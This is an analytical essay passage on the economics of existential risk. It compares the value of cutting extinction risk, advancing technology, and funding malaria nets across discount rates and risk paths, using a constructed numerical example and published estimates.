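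The 2024 model addresses part of Thorstad's objection to the 2020 version, but it still assumes that giving up consumption can always offset the danger from technology (β > α). If later inventions let a small group kill everyone cheaply, extra safety spending might not keep up. If β ≤ α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so growth can affect only the timing of the catastrophe.

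A comment on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different problem. If risk is low now but would peak very high with further growth, stagnating might be better than crossing the peak. If the present hazard is 0.01% a year, stagnating gives an expected future of 10,000 years. If the chance of surviving the peak is only 14%, someone who doesn't discount should prefer crossing it only if the safe period beyond would last more than about 74,000 years. At δ = 1%, stagnating is worth 99 of a possible 100 discounted years, so crossing the peak can't be worthwhile for safety alone.

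### Speeding up safety selectively

According to the same forum discussion, society could flatten the risk curve by spending a larger share on safety while growth continues as before, and most people worried about existential risk seem to favour this over slower growth.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, lowering the hazard by 10% at every future date would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 68%, roughly four times the gain from leaping ten years ahead in technology. They agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than speeding or slowing all research. They advise people who care only about survival to welcome most technological progress and to favour safety measures that are well targeted and don't slow progress much.

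Research on protection can be hard to separate from research on the danger. Amodei argues that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, so some safety work may have to wait for more capable systems.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a policy for putting safety first without permanently falling behind, in which a laboratory initially devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. At the lowest research productivity that allows this policy to meet its limits on both risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% comes from an example by the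 forecasting group AI Futures Project, not from measurement.

### If progress also brings the end forward

Faster progress may be less beneficial than it appears, even when it leaves total risk unchanged. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he uses this model to ask what would happen if every kind of progress came a year earlier.

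The answer depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose technology speeds up progress by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, it trades a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final quality. If life becomes ten times as good by then, the gain is worth nine years at today's quality. But if progress itself ends humanity, for example through an invention that inevitably leads to extinction, the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity then loses a year at today's quality without gaining one later. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

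He doesn't try to estimate which kind of end is more likely. If life will become ten times as good, the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, so advancing progress has a positive expected value unless the chance of a self-inflicted end is above 90%.

If humanity could last a million years, getting the benefits of technology a year earlier is worth no more than cutting existential risk by about one in a million, even if humanity's end date is fixed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year advance raises the chance of survival by more than six in 10,000. For someone who doesn't discount the future, the effect of faster technology on risk therefore matters hundreds of times more than getting its benefits sooner.

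Pure time preference can make faster progress look beneficial even when it brings extinction sooner. Suppose quality of life grows by 0.5% a year for a thousand years, until progress causes extinction. Without discounting, making everything happen a year earlier loses the equivalent of a year at today's level of well-being. At δ = 1%, the same change appears to gain about that much, because the better years come sooner and the missing year at the end has almost no weight. Ord finds this a troubling basis for promoting progress, since it benefits earlier people at the expense of those who would have lived last.

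Ord's argument concerns the timing of progress, so it doesn't show that stagnation would be better. It is also compatible with advancing some kinds of progress more than others. If advancing everything would do harm but advancing some parts would do good, then advancing the remaining parts must do more harm than advancing everything. Ord suggests this could mean speeding up moral and institutional progress while delaying some science, technology and economic growth.

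## The options on one scale

The following hypothetical numerical example compares safety, speed and aid at the same discount rates and odds of survival. It does not come from the literature.

The world has eight billion people, and their combined well-being this year counts as 1. In year 10 a new technology makes everyone's life twice as good, permanently. The funder has three options:

- Action A removes 0.1 percentage points from the chance of extinction in a danger that will strike today or never.
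- Action B brings the technology forward from year 10 to year 9.
- Action C saves children who would otherwise die of malaria.

Existential risk is either 20% in every century, or 20% in the first century and 0.1% in each later one. Action B leaves these risks unchanged, although in reality faster technology could raise or lower them.

### Working out A and B

A risk of 20% per century is a yearly hazard, h, of 0.223%. If it persists, the combined discount rate is k = δ + h. The value of the future is an endless stream of 1 a year starting today, plus a second stream of 1 a year starting in year 10:

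V = 1/k + e^(−10k)/k.

With no pure time preference, 1/k is 448.1 and e^(−10k) is 0.978, so V = 448.1 + 438.3 = 886.4 years of present world value. Action A saves a thousandth of that, or 0.89 years.

Action B adds one extra unit of well-being between year 9 and year 10. Its weight is close to that of the midpoint, so

B = e^(−9.5k) = 0.98.

If risk falls after the first century, V has two parts:

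V = [1 + e^(−10k) − 2e^(−100k)]/k + 2e^(−100k)/(δ + h₂).

The later hazard, h₂, is 0.0010005% a year. At δ = 0, the first century contributes 169 years. Humanity then has an 80% chance of reaching a safe period worth 2 a year, which contributes 2 × 0.8/0.000010005 = 159,920 years. The total is 160,089 years, and action A is worth 160. Action B is still worth 0.98, because the hazard in the first ten years is the same on both paths.

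Repeating these steps at other rates gives:

| δ | V, persistent risk | V, falling risk | A, persistent risk | A, falling risk | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 886 | 160,089 | 0.89 | 160 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 609 | 1,594 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 154 | 165 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

### What reverses the ranking

Without pure time preference (δ = 0), speed is slightly better than safety if risk persists, but safety is worth over 160 times as much as speed if risk falls. At δ = 0.1%, speed is still better if risk persists and safety is still better if risk falls, but safety is then worth less than twice as much as speed. At δ = 1%, speed is worth between five and six times as much as safety whether or not risk falls, and the fall in later risk adds only 7% to the value of A. If risk falls, the two actions are equally valuable at a δ of about 0.17%.

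A funder who is unsure which path is right can average the two values of A. With no pure time preference, A beats B if the chance that risk will fall is above about 1 in 1,700. At δ = 0.1%, the required chance rises to 37%. At δ = 1%, A doesn't beat B even if risk is certain to fall.

The ranking also depends on the sizes chosen for the two actions. The next table gives the cut in extinction risk that would be worth exactly as much as having the technology a year earlier, in percentage points:

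| δ | Persistent risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.54 |

By the same figures, an increase of six in a million in immediate risk would be enough to cancel the benefit of acceleration for someone who doesn't discount and expects risk to fall.

Doubling the quality of every life is a very large gain. If the technology improved life by only 10%, then at δ = 0 B would be worth 0.10, while A would be worth 0.49 even under persistent risk. At δ = 1%, the two would be almost equal.

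### The price of saving a life

We need a current price for Action C. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for malaria nets.

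A newer estimate comes from GiveWell's largest grant ever. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the $276 million grant will pay for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029 and prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,119 per death prevented.

Suppose each child saved would live another 60 years. In the example, that means 10 years at today's quality of life and 50 at twice that quality, which is equivalent to 110 years at today's quality. The risk of a catastrophe during the child's lifetime reduces this to 102. Under persistent risk and with no pure time preference, action A is worth 0.886 × 8 billion = 7.1 billion life-years. Saving 69 million children with nets would do as much good, at a cost of $285 billion. If action A costs more than that, nets do more good per dollar.

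| δ | Break-even price of A, persistent risk | Break-even price of A, falling risk | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $285 billion | $52 trillion | $315 billion |
| 0.1% | $202 billion | $529 billion | $322 billion |
| 1% | $67 billion | $72 billion | $388 billion |

Discounting makes speed look better relative to nets because the benefit of B arrives within ten years, while the benefits of saving a child are spread over 60 years.

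Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so nobody could spend these sums on nets and still save a life for every $4,119. A single donor who gives a million dollars can buy enough nets to save about 243 children. At δ = 0, a safety grant of the same size does as much good if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 285 million under persistent risk, or by 1 in 52 billion if risk falls.

The calculation is different for someone who counts only people alive today. If those people have 40 years left on average, action A is as cost-effective as nets at a cost of between $21 billion and $24 billion, for every value of δ in the table and on either path of risk. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* suggests that even fairly small cuts in extinction risk could be highly cost-effective on such a view. That is possible only if the cuts cost well below what a total utilitarian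 would pay.

### What a cut in risk costs

Published assumptions about risk reduction can be put in the same units. The last column below scales each one to a cut of 0.1 percentage points:

| Source and danger | Assumption | Price of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley: AI, pandemics and nuclear war | $400 billion removes 0.1 to 0.5 points | $80–400 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill: AI | $1 billion removes 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion |
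| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk estimate: pandemics | $250 billion removes 0.02 points | $1.25 trillion |
| Jones, baseline: AI | 32% of a year's US GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% | $10 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill: pandemics | $250 billion removes 1 in 2.2 million | $550 trillion |

Most of these figures are prices per unit of risk reduction, and they don't imply that the full 0.1 points could be bought at that rate. Greaves and MacAskill put total AI risk at only 0.1%, so a 0.1-point cut would eliminate it, and the last part would surely cost more than the first. Their estimate of pandemic risk is far below 0.1 points, so a cut of that size is impossible. Shulman and Thornley's figure also counts catastrophes that leave survivors, so it understates the cost of preventing extinction.

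If risk falls and δ is zero, every price in the table except the last is below the $52 trillion at which nets become better. At δ = 1%, every price is too high, though Shulman and Thornley's most favourable figure comes close. Jones's price for AI safety differs from Greaves and MacAskill's by a factor of 100, but this doesn't change the choice in either case. The difference matters most when risk persists and δ is zero. AI safety then beats nets by a factor of almost three at $100 billion and loses by a factor of 35 at $10 trillion.

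Asteroid defence has a better-known cost, but it can remove little risk. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that tracking dangerous asteroids and testing a way to deflect one would cost about $250 million a year, and assumes this would be 50% effective against those that threaten extinction. Even if asteroids accounted for all of the natural risk, which Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred years of this spending would total $25 billion and remove 0.005 percentage points. AI Impacts adds that nobody knows whether an asteroid would need deflecting in that time, or how often.

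### How the evidence differs

The price of saving a child is uncertain too, but researchers can check most of the steps behind it. GiveWell (2024) works through an example from Nigeria:

1. At $1.37 each, $3,000 buys 2,189 monthly courses of preventive malaria medicine, enough to protect 498 young children for a full season.
2. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in the wider protected population would die of malaria each year, 2.9 of them in the season when the medicine works.
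3. Trials suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or 1.3.
4. Some of the money only replaces what other funders would have spent, which lowers the estimate to one life.

For the Congo grant, GiveWell also studied the effect of earlier campaigns. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a comparison of nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower where the nets were newer. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell was still reviewing the results when it described the work.

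GiveWell thinks its estimate of malaria's share of child deaths in the country could be off by 30% in either direction. It also expects that families would have received 46 million of the 92 million nets anyway, and it doesn't know how other funders will react to a grant this large. Even so, the middle half of its estimates of the grant's cost-effectiveness spans only a factor of four.

Nothing similar exists for existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that no randomised trial could test whether a project prevents extinction. Researchers could study an intermediate outcome instead, such as whether lobbying leads to new safety laws, but most types of project are too rare or too varied to compare reliably. Training fellowships are an exception, because researchers could compare applicants just above the bar for acceptance with those just below it.

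Even with such a study, someone would still have to guess how much ten more safety researchers from a fellowship, or a new law won by lobbying, lowered the chance of extinction, and that is the hardest step. An estimate of a safety grant's effect also needs GiveWell's correction for money that other funders would have supplied.

### How the path of risk changes Rethink Priorities' comparison

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a software tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The tool was part of a research series intended partly to test whether maximising expected value implies prioritising existential risk above everything else. Users can change the assumptions. Rethink Priorities considers the tool inadequate for "definitive comparisons".

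A technical report in the series extends the simple model of a constant hazard to other risk paths, including a time of perils and a series of "Great Filters", obstacles that few civilisations get past. This lets Rethink Priorities test how much the value of risk reduction depends on the path that risk takes.

The cross-cause tool also has a time limit. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* notes that it counts no effects of risk reduction after the year 3023. The next table applies a similar limit to the constructed example. It gives the value of action A at δ = 0 when risk stays at 20% per century for different lengths of time and then falls to 0.1%:

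| Centuries at 20% risk | A, counting the whole future | A, counting only 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 128 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.79 |

B is worth 0.98, so with the whole future included, safety beats speed if the dangerous period lasts no more than 34 centuries. With the time limit, the period has to end within four centuries. At Jones's price for AI safety, A does more good than nets with the whole future included if the danger ends within eight centuries, but never with the time limit. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, A does more good than nets in every row of both columns.

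If risk falls after one century, ignoring everything beyond 1,000 years reduces the value of A about as much as a pure time preference of 0.1% a year. *Reducing the nearterm risk* defends this cutoff by comparing it with health programmes, whose measurable effects fade within a few decades. The comparison is weak because extinction is permanent, while a malaria season passes whether or not anyone acts. A gradual fade, as in Tarsney's model, is easier to defend than a cutoff. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* estimates how quickly uncertainty grows with time and shows how this can lead someone to rely less on long-term estimates. It also warns that low confidence in each scenario makes it hard to be confident in any one estimate of the value of risk reduction.

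### When saving a life changes the population for good

All these prices are based on the assumption that the benefit of a net ends when the child it saved dies, but that child may go on to have children. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that if we give future people full weight, we have to count effects on later generations for aid as well as for safety.

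They compare dangers with a "long-term value ratio":

share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost.

For extinction the ratio is 1, because everyone dies and nobody comes afterwards. If a war kills half the population and numbers soon recover, the ratio is close to zero. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about present lives and have already divided their safety budget so that the last dollar spent on each danger does equal good. Under these assumptions, a donor who cares about all generations should add money where the ratio is highest. The assumption about budgets is doubtful, since governments seem to neglect rare catastrophes more than common ones. If they do, an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction could do more good than the ratio implies.

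Whether population recovers depends on how people decide how many children to have, and standard models disagree:

- If social norms set family size, a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until numbers recover.
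- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern families, survivors are richer but also earn higher wages, so time spent raising children costs them more. With the values Alexandrie and Eden choose, population partly recovers from losses below 13%, but larger losses grow over time.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* reports that in Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro-Becker model, the ratio peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. After such a disaster, the long-run population would be more than 80% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie and Eden caution against drawing strong conclusions from this figure.

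They are more confident about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all factories, machines and buildings, each survivor would have the same income as before and no economic reason to have more children. The population would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie adds that this holds in the Malthusian model only if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

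The same reasoning works in reverse for saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving a child with bed nets for $5,000 and giving the child's community $40,000, about the amount of capital the world has per person. With that money, the extra child leaves wages and wealth unchanged, so the population stays larger by one part in eight billion forever. If there will be 10^24 future lives, each $100 adds about 275 billion of them. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds 200 million.

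Alexandrie and Eden leave out Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a trillion lives per $100 for AI safety. On that estimate, preventing extinction is still almost four times better than nets and capital together.

In the constructed example, a permanent increase of a thousandth in the population is worth the same as Action A at any discount rate and on any path of risk, because each is worth a thousandth of the future's value. Comparing them therefore doesn't require settling either disputed rate. Saving eight million children and providing capital for each would cost about $353 billion at GiveWell's latest price. If social norms determine family size, the capital is unnecessary and the cost drops to $33 billion, which is lower than any published price for the same cut in extinction risk.

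These results hold only if the effect on population lasts as long as humanity does. Parents whose child survives might have fewer children later. Malthusian limits might also return, either because groups with high birth rates come to dominate or because AI and machines multiply until they run short of energy or land. Alexandrie and Eden themselves question whether the Barro-Becker model will hold indefinitely, since technology may change how people reproduce.

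But even a small chance of a permanent effect matters, just as a small chance of lasting safety does. Suppose risk falls after this century, δ is zero, and there is a 10% chance that saving a child raises the population permanently. The price at which action A matches nets then drops from $52 trillion to about $330 billion. AI safety still beats nets at Greaves and MacAskill's price, but not at Jones's.

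In a Malthusian world, saving lives has no lasting effect on population, but adding natural resources does. Alexandrie and Eden apply this to space. Each year, the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of all reachable matter permanently out of reach. Settling other galaxies a year earlier would therefore be worth as much as lowering extinction risk by one in five billion.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* objects that donors can't pay for protection against disasters of only one size. Stockpiles and disease monitoring, for example, reduce the chance of mild epidemics, of pandemics that kill a third of humanity, and of extinction. Because money meant to prevent extinction also helps prevent smaller disasters, and vice versa, the programmes differ less than the ratios imply, though this doesn't show which programme is best.
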